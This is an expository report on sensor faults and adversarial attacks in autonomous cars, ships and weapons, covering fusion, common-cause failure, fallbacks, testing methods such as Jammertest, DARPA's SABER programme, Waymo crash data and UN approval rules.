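| Distance | How close the false or missing object is to the vehicle | Hard braking or a collision requires a close object |
| Movement | Whether the vehicle is moving, and whether the error changes over time | Tracking and prediction errors require a changing error |

The graph does not include probabilities. Two researchers drew each attack's graph separately and then reconciled their versions, and 15 specialists checked graphs of papers they had written or knew well. At least 90% rated the graphs correct or largely correct, but only 53% approved of how the graphs handle uncertainty. The specialists can spot a misreading of papers they know, but they are less able to judge whether an attack would succeed against a commercial car.

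Tracking filters out detection errors that appear in few frames, but it makes frequent errors steadier. Suppose a tracker accepts a new object once the detector has reported it in at least three of five frames, and that the frames are independent. A random false detection that appears in 10% of frames is accepted less than 1% of the time. A spoofed object that appears in 70% of frames is accepted 84% of the time, and the tracker then fills in the missing frames.

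Accidental errors can build up over several frames too. *The missing link* (2021), on safety arguments for perception software, gives the example of a car that repeatedly misjudges an oncoming vehicle's position, so it gets the vehicle's speed wrong and turns left across its path. At ten frames a second, a position error that grows by 30 centimetres per frame makes the estimated speed wrong by 3 metres per second, even though no single position looks badly wrong.

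### A false vehicle 40 metres ahead

An attacker could try to make a car brake hard by faking a vehicle directly in front of it. With the lidar from the earlier example, this would take about 8,700 false points at 5 metres but only about 140 at 40 metres.

Zhang and colleagues describe a way round this, in which the attacker fakes a moving vehicle farther away and the car's software predicts that it will move into the car's path. Suppose the car is travelling at 15 metres per second. The false vehicle is 40 metres ahead in the next lane, moving at 5 metres per second and drifting towards the car's lane at 1.2 metres per second. The detector reports it in most frames, and the tracker links those reports into a steady track. The prediction software extends the track by three seconds, by which time the false vehicle would have moved 3.6 metres sideways, about the width of a lane, and the gap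 would have shrunk to 10 metres. The planner brakes hard to avoid the predicted conflict while the false points are still about 40 metres away.

The false vehicle must move convincingly, so its positions have to be accurate. At ten frames a second, an error of half a metre between two frames adds 5 metres per second to its apparent speed, as much as its intended speed. A tracker would smooth out some of this error. The lidar data must also outweigh the camera images, which show an empty road. Zhang and colleagues think existing equipment could produce a sustained, moving false object, but they did not demonstrate the whole sequence on a moving car.

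### What stops most attacks

Zhang and colleagues conclude that many published attacks would have trouble causing harm on a real road. Researchers had tested only four of 59 attacks on object detection or localization against a system with sensor fusion. If a laser removes a car from the lidar data, a camera may still detect it.

Attacks are also less precise outdoors, where light and weather change and the attacker rarely knows the victim's exact sensors and software. Some published attacks require information that a roadside attacker would not have. For example, one that uses false GPS signals to distort lidar data requires the victim's own lidar readings. Researchers in one study also found it much harder to sustain a prediction error over six frames than to cause it in one.

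Simplified test software can make an attack look stronger than it is. Researchers have successfully attacked a learned predictor in Apollo, a driving system from the Chinese company Baidu. But Apollo uses that predictor only when another road user is close and the road has no clear lane markings. It also smooths each object's path and may not predict the movement of slow objects at all. One published attack makes a car brake for a parked vehicle by causing the car's software to predict wrongly that the vehicle will move, but Apollo would make no prediction for a parked vehicle.

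Some errors cause harm only in particular situations. A misread sign or a short processing delay leads to a crash only if other traffic is in the way at the time.

Other steps in the software make small errors larger. In a demonstration on recorded driving data, Zhang and colleagues switched a nearby car's label between "car" and "motorcycle" for half a second. The tracker discarded the car's history, leaving the software too little data to predict the car's path. The Uber car in Tempe lost a pedestrian's history in much the same way, without an attacker. In another demonstration, an error of less than a metre in the vehicle's own position shifted where the software placed every object around it, and the software wrongly predicted that another vehicle would accelerate towards it. These single examples show that such errors can spread, but not how often they do.

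### The same conditions at sea and in war

The graph does not cover ships or weapons, but similar conditions apply to them. A ship's software usually has minutes to act, so a false echo that lasts a few seconds seldom causes harm. A slow GNSS drift lasts long enough to cause harm, and it can pass the innovation test the whole time.

A weapon can do harm after a much shorter error than a car can, because a launch is usually irreversible. A car that brakes for a false vehicle can release the brakes when it disappears, but a wrong label on an aircraft only has to last until the missile is launched. Because the aircraft is real, other sensors confirm that something is there, which may increase confidence in the track without testing the label. On the *Gettysburg*, which had a human crew, the radar correctly showed something approaching, but the faulty IFF was part of the reason it wasn't labeled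 "friendly".

### When fusion corrects an error

Whether sensor fusion corrects an error depends on the rule for combining the sensors. Suppose each sensor misses 5% of real objects and reports a false object 1% of the time, and their errors are independent:

| Rule for reporting an object | Real objects missed | False reports |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor alone | 5% | 1% |
| Either of two sensors detects it | 0.25% | 2% |
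| Both of two sensors detect it | 9.75% | 0.01% |
| At least two of three sensors detect it | 0.7% | 0.03% |

If an attacker adds a false vehicle to the lidar data, a system that requires lidar and another sensor to agree will reject it, while a system that accepts either sensor will brake for it. If the attacker instead hides a pedestrian from the lidar, the first system will miss the pedestrian and the second will brake. A two-out-of-three vote corrects for one deceived sensor in both cases, but only while the other two are working, and in thick fog radar may be the only sensor that still works.

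In many newer systems, a neural network learns how much weight to give each sensor instead of following a fixed rule, and engineers can't easily check those weights in advance. In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) ran a camera detector and a lidar detector separately on the same scenes. The camera was the only sensor to detect 16.8% of traffic cones, compared with 2.9% of trucks. Objects that only the camera detected were most common 10 to 30 metres away, where designers often expect lidar to be more reliable. A network that strongly favours lidar at that range could therefore discard the only correct detection of a cone. When Cao and colleagues gave four fusion networks a map of where each sensor tends to fail, average precision rose modestly, by up to 1.3 points.

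Tian, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems*, tested whether sensor faults could cause safety violations despite Apollo's sensor fusion. They ran simulated drives with and without a fault, such as a cracked lens or a misaligned lidar, and counted only the violations the fault caused. They then reproduced more than 60% of those violations on a real vehicle. Their software searched for the fault settings most likely to cause violations, so the results cannot be used to estimate how often ordinary faults would do so.

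Fusion has particular difficulty with errors that arise between the sensor and the fusion step. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists frozen frames, delays and calibration faults, which can occur while each sensor appears to work normally. When Zhang and colleagues delayed recorded lidar data by one second, a widely used fusion network missed a vehicle 10 metres ahead. At 50 kilometres an hour a car travels 14 metres in that second, so the lidar and camera data no longer show the same scene. Such a delay can come from an attack or, as Bulusu points out, from an overloaded computer that falls behind without raising an alarm.

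### Failures with a shared cause

Two channels each fail once in 1,000 uses. If their failures are independent, both fail together once in a million uses (1/1,000 × 1/1,000). Now suppose that 5% of each channel's failures come from a cause that disables the other channel too. Engineers call this share β, and the chance that both channels fail is

P(both) = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

where p is the chance that one channel fails. The first term is 50 in a million and the second is 0.9 in a million, so both channels fail about 51 times in a million uses.

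A third channel would barely help if the shared cause disables all three, because that cause alone still produces 50 failures in a million. Making each channel ten times as reliable would cut the total to about 5 in a million. Halving β would roughly halve the total, even if neither channel became more reliable.

Designers often have little data on β. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) reviewed some 12,000 maintenance records from six oil and gas installations and suggested a β of 15% for gas detectors, fire detectors and process transmitters, where an industry handbook had given 6% or 7%. With a β of 15%, the two channels above would fail together about 151 times in a million. The share of common cause failures varied widely between installations, and an oil platform's detectors differ greatly from a car's. The study is still a reason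 to be wary of low values that nobody has checked against field data.

A storm can cause two sensors to fail together even if they have no parts in common. Suppose each sensor fails once in 10,000 uses in good weather and once in ten uses in storms, and storms account for 0.9% of uses. Each sensor then fails about once in 1,000 uses overall. But both fail together about 90 times in a million uses, almost always in a storm, even though their failures within the storm are independent.

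*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) argues that camera and lidar errors are close to independent. Fog, heavy rain and snow affect both sensors, but according to the paper, the camera would tend to miss objects and the lidar to report false ones, so the two would seldom make the same mistake. If the errors are independent, testers can verify a combined error rate of one in a billion hours by showing that each sensor fails no more than about once in 32,000 hours. Measuring the combined rate directly would take more than a billion hours of driving.

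However, fog also weakens lidar echoes, so lidar can miss the same objects as the camera. In Cao and colleagues' data, the camera detector missed 53.6% of objects and the lidar detector missed 39.8%. If those misses were independent, they would have overlapped on about 21% of objects, but the actual overlap was 31.2%. Part of the difference arises because distant objects are hard for both to detect. Within 10 metres, the overlap was still 5.2%, compared with 2.9% if the misses were independent. A detection in the wrong place counts as a miss in these figures, so they overstate how often a car would have no warning.

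Two networks trained on the same recordings may also miss the same unfamiliar objects. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (2021) reports preliminary evidence that networks' errors can't be assumed independent even when they use different sources of data. The paper adds that its results do not apply directly to sensors as different as cameras, lidar and radar.

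On a ship, the shared cause may be a single GNSS receiver that supplies several systems, as on the crewed *Rosco Poplar*. *Feedback Loops and Fundamental Flaws in Autonomous Warships* (Panter and Falcone, 2022) describes another shared cause on uncrewed ships, whose computers monitor the power and cooling systems but also depend on them. A cooling fault can therefore shut down the computers that should have detected it.

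### Stopping, drifting and holding fire

A fallback is what a system does when it can no longer trust its own picture of the world. The options differ greatly between sectors:

| Machine | Usual fallback | What it still needs | Remaining danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | Slow down, pull over or stop | Steering and braking for several seconds | Stopping in the path of traffic |
| Ship | Slow down, hold position or anchor | Engine power and a position, or shallow water | Drifting aground or into other ships |
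| Drone | Hover, land or fly home | Working motion sensors, and a position to fly home | Drifting away or landing on people |
| Weapon | Hold fire or abort the attack | Time before an incoming threat arrives | A missile or drone that gets through |

A car has the simplest fallback, which is to stop. But braking gently from 100 kilometres an hour, at 3 metres per second squared, takes about nine seconds and 129 metres, and the car has to steer with whatever reliable data it has left while it stops. Pulling over can also be the wrong choice, as it was when a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco.

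A ship takes far longer to stop. A cargo ship that slows evenly from 12 knots to a stop in ten minutes travels one nautical mile. A one-knot current then carries it another nautical mile every hour unless it anchors or uses its engines to stay in place. Staying in place usually requires a reliable position fix, which the ship may have lost.

Mechanical faults can also take away a ship's fallback. Panter and Falcone recount that the uncrewed *Mayflower* research ship crossed the Atlantic in 2022 with its sensors and software working well, but had electrical power problems. An earlier attempt had ended when a metal coupling on the generator failed. A crew can tighten a loose cable or clear a blocked cooling inlet, but on an uncrewed ship the same small fault may last until the ship reaches port or help arrives.

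An attacker loses little by holding fire, because a munition that can't identify its target can usually give up the attack. A defender's risk in holding fire depends on how many of the approaching tracks are hostile. When few are, a battery that fires at everything while IFF is down will mostly shoot at harmless aircraft. During a heavy missile attack, holding fire may leave the battery and the people it protects exposed.

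Panter and Falcone, one former and one serving naval officer, fear that failing sensors could also push human commanders to fire early. The US Navy plans to put many of its sensors on uncrewed ships, which Panter and Falcone expect to break down sooner than the crewed ships that carry missiles. Commanders might therefore fire while they still have some idea of where the targets are. The argument is based on ship design and has no combat data to support it.

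### Handing control to a person

To take over, a person must notice the problem, understand it and act. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on drivers who take over from an automated car. It cites an analysis of 520 cases in which takeover time averaged 2.72 seconds, though the averages for individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Some drivers take much longer than average, so a warning designed for the average driver leaves them too little time. Takeover time is also measured only up to the first deliberate steering or braking, when the driver may not yet have the situation under control.

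Many experiments give drivers seven seconds to take over, which several studies found too short. Suggested times range from 5 to 15 seconds. On average, the studies that Liang and colleagues compared called for about six seconds beyond the takeover time, or almost nine seconds in all. At 108 kilometres an hour, a car covers about 260 metres in that time, which is farther than the 200-metre range of the lidar in the earlier fog example. When fog cuts that range to 61 metres, an obstacle comes into range only two seconds ahead. A car can give nine seconds' warning before it reaches the end of its mapped area, but it can seldom do so for an obstacle that its sensors have only just detected, and it gives no warning if a sensor fails without the car detecting it.

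*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) reports measurements from real roads of cars with Level 2 assistance, which a human driver supervises throughout. In 2,031 takeovers, the car was still closing on a vehicle ahead when the assistance switched off. In 78.5% of these cases, the minimum time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) was lower in the five seconds after the handover than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the handover.

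A falling time to collision doesn't prove that the driver acted too late. A vehicle 20 metres behind another and closing at 10 metres per second has a time to collision of two seconds. Braking at 3 metres per second squared would avoid the crash if the vehicle ahead kept its speed, but the time to collision would keep falling for the first 1.8 seconds of braking. The 78.5% is also high partly because Wang and Zhou chose cases in which the gap was already closing. Across all the takeovers they could compare, the figure was 62.5%.

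Wang and Zhou also reviewed 749 safety-critical takeovers on video. In 323 of them, the car was rapidly approaching a vehicle in its path, and the time to collision fell below two seconds in 40% of those cases. In about 30% of the 323, the recorded sensor data omitted the vehicle ahead, registered it late or did not match the video. The recordings don't show whether a sensor, the tracker or the data logging was at fault. These drivers could still see the road through the windscreen. A remote operator of a ship or drone may have more time, but must rely on the machine's sensors unless another source is available.

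## Testing performance under faults and attacks

To find out how often a sensor error will end in a crash, developers can test the machine in settings ranging from a computer running recorded data to a road with paying passengers. In more realistic settings, testers usually have less control over the conditions and can repeat them less often.

| Method | What testers vary | What they measure | What it misses |
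|---|---|---|---|
| Component benchmark | Fog, blur or patches added to recorded data | Share of objects detected | How the rest of the machine would respond |
| Simulation with injected faults | Type, size and timing of faults, and the traffic | Collisions and near misses | Anything the simulator models wrongly or leaves out |
| Closed track | Speed, dummies, lighting, dirt on sensors | Stopping distance, warning time | Rare combinations, because each run takes minutes |
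| Live interference exercise | Strength, type and source of real radio signals | Errors in position and time, speed of recovery | Usually the steering, the other sensors and the traffic |
| Red-team attack | Whatever the attackers choose | Loss of performance, cost of the attack | Attacks the team did not think of |
| Monitored operation | Nothing on purpose | Crashes and injuries per mile | Conditions and attacks that have not yet occurred |

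### Detection scores and component attacks

Two detectors can each find 99% of the pedestrians in a test set, counted image by image, yet differ greatly in how often they miss a pedestrian altogether. If the misses fall at random, a pedestrian who goes undetected in one image will almost certainly be detected in the next, a tenth of a second later. A car that has to stop for five pedestrians an hour will then practically never miss one altogether. But if the detector never finds one particular pedestrian out of every 100, perhaps because she uses a wheelchair, the same car will miss one about every 20 hours.

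The score also applies only to the mix of scenes in the test set. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, define accuracy as the chance of an acceptable response to an input from a given distribution. They treat stability (how much the output changes when the input changes slightly) and robustness (whether performance falls off gradually near the edge of the design conditions) separately. A detector can be accurate without being stable or robust. Benchmarks with added fog or snow test the robustness of one component, but they don't show whether the car would have braked.

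Published success rates for attacks have a similar gap. The risk to the whole system is a product of several probabilities:

P(harm) = P(attack) × P(component errs | attack) × P(machine acts | error) × P(harm | action)

The vertical bar means "given", so each factor counts only the cases in which the previous step succeeded. A sticker might fool a detector in 90% of attempts. If the car acts on the error in 10% of those cases, and one in five of those actions causes a collision, the attack causes a collision in 1.8% of attempts. Researchers who test only the detector would report the 90%. Even at 1.8%, a sticker that stays up while 1,000 such cars pass it would cause about 18 collisions.

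Laboratory tests cannot measure the first factor, P(attack), because it depends on who wants to do harm. It may rise suddenly when a war begins or somebody publishes a cheap method of attack.

### Measures for the whole machine

Four measures come closer to what passengers and bystanders care about. Missed hazards per hour counts the times the machine failed to act on a hazard or acted too late. False actions per hour counts hard braking, sharp turns or shots that no real hazard justified. Testers need both figures, because a car could do well on one of them just by braking constantly or never braking at all.

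Time to detect a fault runs from the start of the fault until the machine raises an effective alarm or changes its behaviour. On the crewed *Royal Majesty*, more than 33 hours passed without the autopilot detecting the GPS failure. The last measure is the distance the machine travels between the start of the fault and a safe state. For a car that brakes to a stop, this is

d = v(t₁ + t₂) + v²/2a

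where v is speed, t₁ the time to detect the fault, t₂ the time to react and a the deceleration. At 15 metres per second, a car that takes four seconds to detect a fault and half a second to react, then brakes at 3 metres per second squared, travels 105 metres. Braking twice as hard saves 19 metres. Detecting the fault in one second instead of four saves 45.

If a ship moving at 12 knots takes ten minutes to detect a fault, it travels two nautical miles in that time, in addition to the distance it needs to stop.

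An average failure rate can hide a much higher rate in dangerous conditions. A car might miss one hazard per 1,000 hours in clear weather and one per ten hours in thick fog. If fog makes up 1% of its driving, the overall rate is about one miss per 500 hours, and half of the misses happen in fog. Testers who drove only in clear weather would report half the true rate.

Gorman and Payne (2019), in *Using Resilience to Inform Autonomous System Reliability Assessment*, recommend assessing autonomous ships under every applicable condition and weighting each by its likelihood. They also want to measure how far a ship's capability falls after something goes wrong, how much of it returns and how quickly. Reliability analysis usually relies on a fault tree, which combines the failure probabilities of parts into one for the whole system. They argue that fault trees handle recovery poorly. Recovery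 matters at sea because some faults persist until a person can repair them. Gorman and Payne propose a concept but provide no trial data from a ship.

### Simulation, closed tracks and the rule of three

A simulator can disable a camera at the same moment in thousands of runs while changing only the traffic. To estimate a failure rate, testers sample conditions in proportion to how often they occur. To find as many kinds of failure as possible, they use software to search for the worst conditions. *White paper* (2026), on moving civilian research into defence systems, recommends this kind of search because it could reveal failures caused by degraded GPS or adversarial inputs far more cheaply than fielding the system would. It describes the method as fairly mature, but lists jamming, spoofing and sensor denial as next steps.

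Closed-track tests use real sensors, brakes and wet roads. Testers can smear mud on a lidar and measure how far from a dummy the car stops. They can also run the same scene in a simulator, and if the two distances differ, the simulator needs correcting. However, track tests cannot practically establish a very low failure rate.

If every trial has the same chance p of failure and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would be only 5% likely:

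(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, showing a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. On a track where each run takes five minutes, that is 2,500 hours, or more than 300 eight-hour days. If one trial fails, the number needed rises to about 47,000, and if two fail, it rises to about 63,000. A system with a true failure rate of 1 in 100,000, ten times better than required, still has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 30,000 trials.

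The trials also have to be independent. Running 300 scenes 100 times each, with slightly different lighting, produces 30,000 runs. If the car handles a given scene the same way every time, those runs amount to only 300 independent trials, and the upper bound is 1%. Strictly speaking, a software update resets the count, since the earlier trials tested a different version.

### When an adversary picks the inputs

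The rule of three puts an upper bound on the failure rate averaged over the conditions that testers sampled. An attacker can choose the input, and needs only one that makes the system fail, even if the average failure rate is low.

If a detector fails on a pattern that appears in one ordinary scene in a million, it has a 97% chance of passing 30,000 random trials without a failure. But someone who discovers the pattern can print it and make the detector fail every time. More random trials would tighten the bound on the average failure rate without protecting against such an attack.

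*White paper* argues that validation in normal conditions provides no evidence of how a system behaves once an adversary is present. That is slightly too strong, because a car that fails in ordinary fog will probably fail in a smokescreen too. But a system that has never failed in normal conditions may still fail under a deliberate attack.

If one fixed attack fails 300 times out of 300, testers can be 95% confident that it works less than 1% of the time with that equipment and in those conditions. But an attacker who learns of the result will try something else. Testers learn more by giving skilled attackers time and inside knowledge, then recording how much of each they needed to succeed.

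### Jammertest

Every September, Norwegian authorities spend a week broadcasting jamming and spoofing signals from the village of Bleik, on the Arctic island of Andøya. Most countries allow such broadcasts only in exceptional circumstances. Mountains shield the Norwegian mainland from the signals. The 2025 exercise drew 360 participants from 120 organisations, according to heise online's *ESA tests GNSS resilience during jamming test in the Arctic* (2025).

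*Jammertest*, a paper by the organisers (Gerrard, Solend and colleagues, 2026), describes the set-up. Participants can expose stationary receivers to strong interference, drive in a convoy with small jammers, or fly aircraft and drones on instrument approaches to a working airport. Some spoofed signals continue smoothly from the genuine ones with only a slight shift, while others are easier to detect because they make an obviously different set of satellites appear. Afterwards the organisers issue a log of every transmission for participants to match to their own recordings.

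Position is not the only thing that can drift. In 2024, engineers gradually strengthened a false signal over about 40 minutes, until a map showed the test site in the Norwegian Sea. To measure the effect on time, they compared a clock exposed to the interference with one connected by optical fibre to a receiver outside the test area. (TechSpot's *Norway spent 40 minutes convincing a helicopter's GPS it was flying* (2026) describes both trials, but its headline wrongly attributes the 40-minute drift to a helicopter, whose false track was a separate demonstration.)

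The main result of the 2026 exercise concerned the signals' arrival times, which Galileo's existing authentication service does not protect. On 16 September, five Galileo satellites broadcast a new service's encrypted ranging signals for two hours, and receivers on Andøya and in the Netherlands calculated their positions from them. In *Galileo's first civil authenticated position fix under spoofing conditions* (2026), the European Space Agency, which helped to design the service, reports that this was its first real-world use for positioning and that the signal stayed reliable under spoofing. The trial shows that the method can work, but two hours is far too short to estimate how often an attacker would defeat it. Validation is due in 2027, before the service becomes operational.

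Simple receivers did much worse. ESA's *Jammertest pumps up the jam in Norway* (2026) reports that spoofing constantly fooled them and map apps placed users in lakes or out at sea. In preliminary results, receivers picked up signals from two test satellites in low orbit despite interference.

RNTF's *Galileo ONSMA impacted by jamming* (November 2026) reported a Finnish finding that strong jamming can degrade the message authentication already in service. A buyer who reads only about the spoofing trial could easily miss this.

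In ESA's *Navigating through interference at Jammertest*, the head of the exercise, Tomas Levin, says it aims to knock out every receiver at some point. Jammertest does not produce a failure rate for receivers, nor is it intended to. The organisers don't collect information about participants' weaknesses and rely on participants to publish it. Companies have more reason to publish successes than failures, so the public results probably look better than the full set would.

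Gerrard and colleagues hope that having "survived Jammertest" will become a selling point, which they prefer to strict regulation. Without a common pass mark, two manufacturers could both make that claim after very different tests. The tests may also cover only part of a machine. Kongsberg's *Jammertest 2026* describes using a car to test the positioning equipment that helps hold ships in place. This exposes the receivers to real interference but doesn't show how a ship's thrusters would respond to a false position.

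### Red teams for military systems

DARPA, the US military's research agency, is trying to build a red team, a group that attacks a system on behalf of its owner, for weapons and vehicles that use AI. Its earlier GARD programme developed ways to evaluate attacks on vision systems that use machine learning. The newer SABER programme is meant to test complete machines in realistic settings. According to DARPA's *SABER*, the operational risk remains largely unknown because researchers have mostly tested attacks under much tighter control than a battlefield allows.

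Bastian (2025) describes two nine-month exercises in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*. In the first, the red team tries to slow or stop an autonomous ground vehicle crossing rough terrain. In the second, it tries to make a drone fail on a reconnaissance or strike mission. The team may combine altered objects, adversarial patterns, hacking and radio interference. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), the red team must also consider effects on several sensors and will receive different amounts of information about the target. This variation matters because an attack that requires the target's complete design is a smaller threat than one that requires only a photograph.

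The programme scores the red team's effectiveness as

R = 1/(θ₁P + θ₂T + θ₃C)

where P is the machine's performance under attack as a fraction of its normal performance, T and C are the time and cost of producing the attack on a standard scale, and the weights θ add up to 1. If a vehicle normally averages 20 kilometres an hour and the attack slows it to 12, P is 0.6. With equal weights and T and C also at 0.6, R is 1.67. Halving the cost raises R to 2, a 20% increase. That would meet the target for the third experiment in each exercise, although the vehicle is no slower than before.

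Taking the cost of attacks into account is a reasonable way to judge a red team, because cheaper attacks are a greater threat, but the resulting score measures danger less well. Average speed is a particularly poor measure of missed hazards. A false obstacle slows the vehicle at once, whereas an attack that hides a ditch does not affect speed until the vehicle drives into it. Counting missed hazards and false actions per hour would distinguish the two kinds of attack.

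Bastian also lists what the US Department of Defense lacked in March 2025, including guidelines for certifying red teams and a place to run combined physical and digital attacks. Cummings, too, has argued for physical test ranges. SABER's exercises are only planned, so they do not show how vulnerable the machines are.

### What 271 million driverless miles can establish

Waymo has published the most informative operating record. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. They had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers on comparable streets. Waymo calculates that this is 82% fewer, or 841 fewer crashes. These figures include any crash in which someone was injured, regardless of who was at fault.

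The rates imply about 183 injury crashes, enough that chance alone leaves the true reduction between 79% and 85%. The way Waymo calculated the human rate matters more. It adjusted that rate for the parts of each city where its cars drive, and raised it because drivers don't report about 32% of injury crashes to the police. Without the second adjustment, the reduction would be about 74%.

An outside analysis by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, reached a similar result. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. It reports 81% fewer injury crashes than for human drivers, and 68% fewer crashes of the kind a person would normally report to the police. In Austin the rate of these reportable crashes was 4% higher than for humans, but the sample was small. IIHS relied on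 Waymo's mileage and crash reports, so it checked the analysis more than the underlying data.

The rule of three also works for miles driven when crashes are rare. Waymo lists no crashes with a serious injury or death in Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, where its cars drove 96.8 million miles. The rule gives a 95% upper bound of 3.1 such crashes per 100 million miles, compared with about 16 for human drivers in the same mix of places. This comparison favours Waymo because the three areas were chosen for having no such crashes. Across all five areas, the published figures imply about three serious crashes, and the upper bound of 2.9 per 100 million miles is still below the human rate of 21. The count could rise, because Waymo classes cases as "unknown" until it obtains the police report.

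The record is much weaker evidence about rare faults. A failure that has never occurred in 271.3 million miles could still occur once every 90 million miles. Waymo's total was just over 220 million miles at the end of March (Quartz, 2026), so the fleet was covering about 50 million miles a quarter. At that pace, such a failure could happen about twice a year. Waymo says it has too few miles to compare deaths separately.

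The figures also can't show how the cars would perform under attack, because crash totals don't record whether anyone was trying to deceive the sensors. If nobody was, even a billion miles of driving wouldn't show how often lidar spoofing succeeds.

The comparison covers surface streets but not freeways, in cities with no appreciable snowfall. Waymo also pools data from many software versions, so a fault in the latest one could be hard to detect among millions of miles driven with older versions. Waymo could have this record and still need to recall its fleet because a car that passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone adds nothing to the injury count.

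The improvement also varies by type of crash. Waymo counts 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. Those totals don't show how often a Waymo car had braked for something that wasn't there, which a count of false actions per hour would show.

### The missing records for ships and weapons

Even among robotaxi companies, Waymo is unusual in publishing how far its cars drive. US regulators require companies to report crashes but not mileage, and IIHS could not calculate crash rates for the other companies because they don't publish their mileage.

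Autonomous ships have far less operating experience. A fleet of 20 uncrewed ships, each at sea for 5,000 hours a year, would accumulate 100,000 hours annually. A year without a collision would put an upper bound on the collision rate of one per 33,000 hours, or about one per ship every seven years, which is too weak a bound to reassure many port authorities. AIS provides an enormous record of crewed ships' reported movements, but it does not show which sensors failed on board or how the crew compensated.

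Even extensive test data may be a poor guide to how autonomous weapons will perform in war. Holland Michel (2021) argues in *Known Unknowns* that these systems can't always be expected to perform as they did in testing, because conflicts are harsh, changeable and full of people trying to deceive them. He also argues that some failures are inevitable and impossible to anticipate. Combat records could help if militaries verified what each weapon hit, but there may be very few engagements to count, as with the 11 by human-operated Patriot batteries in Iraq.

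## What approval rules require for cars, ships and weapons

In Europe, a government approval authority decides whether a car's test results are good enough before the car goes into service. For a ship, the decision falls to the country whose flag it flies, and for a weapon, usually to the armed forces that want to use it. The main rules they apply require the developer to follow a process and then argue, with evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable. These rules set no maximum rate for missed pedestrians or false targets.

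### Hazards without a fault

Carmakers have long used the ISO 26262 standard for hazards caused by faults, such as a broken wire or a software bug. But investigators found no sensor or system fault in the Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe. ISO 21448, *Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards like those in the Tempe crash, which arise even when every part works as designed.

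Engineers who follow ISO 21448 look for triggering conditions, such as a low sun or an overturned lorry, that could turn a design weakness into a hazard. They then improve the design or narrow the conditions in which the car may drive. They test the car against known hazards and use simulation and road driving to search for unknown ones. The developer sets its own target for the remaining risk and must justify that target.

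The standard therefore covers misidentification and sensors that perform badly in rain or glare. It excludes cybersecurity threats, which are covered by ISO/SAE 21434. This split works badly for altered objects. Ivy that half covers a stop sign is a triggering condition, while stickers designed to hide the sign from a neural network are an attack, even though the car may make the same mistake in both cases. Because ISO/SAE 21434 is mainly about the vehicle's own electronics, a developer could follow both standards and never test how the car responds to such stickers.

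UL 4600, an American standard from 2020, covers the whole autonomous vehicle and requires a safety case, a structured argument that links each safety claim to evidence. For example, a carmaker might claim that its car can always stop within the distance its lidar covers in fog. The argument would be that a monitor measures the lidar's range and the car slows to match. The evidence would be tests of the monitor and the brakes. A reviewer would look for flaws, such as a monitor that misclassifies fog as an empty road.

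UL 4600 lists many topics that the safety case must address and requires developers to keep checking their assumptions after deployment. It calls for an independent assessor but sets no pass mark. Both UL 4600 and ISO 21448 are voluntary unless a regulator or contract requires them.

### The UN rules on driverless cars

The safety case is now part of international vehicle rules. On 24 June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global regulations for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The forum adopted two texts because countries belong to two treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under the 1958 Agreement, whose members accept vehicle types approved by an authority in another member country. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under the 1998 Agreement, whose members, including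 the United States and China, agree on technical rules and then work them into national law.

Neither text had much practical force by early December 2026. The 1958 Agreement gives its members six months to object to a new regulation, so Regulation 185 could not yet have taken effect. In January the United States said it would publish the draft of the other text for public comment, and China described a national regulation that would add more detailed provisions.

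A manufacturer must undergo an audit of its safety management, show that its test environments are credible, and monitor its vehicles after launch, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The tests take place on computers, tracks and public roads. In March, a co-chair of the drafting group told the forum that the rules rely more on these duties and the safety case than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

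The rules address degraded sensors mainly through the manufacturer's description of how the vehicle handles failures. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarizes an amendment, proposed two weeks before the vote, that would require manufacturers to describe whether the vehicle responds to a failure with a fallback, a backup, a different kind of system or the removal of some driving functions. They would also have to document the limits of every simulation tool. The distinction between a backup and a different kind of system matters because a second identical lidar gives little protection in fog.

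Flexible rules suit perception because no fixed list of scenes could cover everything a car will meet. However, they leave a great deal to the judgement of the approving authority, on which other countries then rely. At the January meeting, Switzerland asked whether one paragraph on the powers of approval authorities also applied to authorities receiving a vehicle approved in another country. The United Kingdom answered that it applied only to the authority granting the approval. The safety of a driverless car on Swiss roads may therefore depend partly on how thoroughly another country's authority questioned the manufacturer about conditions such as fog.

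The FIA, which represents motoring clubs, makes a similar point in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026). It describes the rules as the start of a framework that will need refining, and warns against treating them as definitive validation of the technology.

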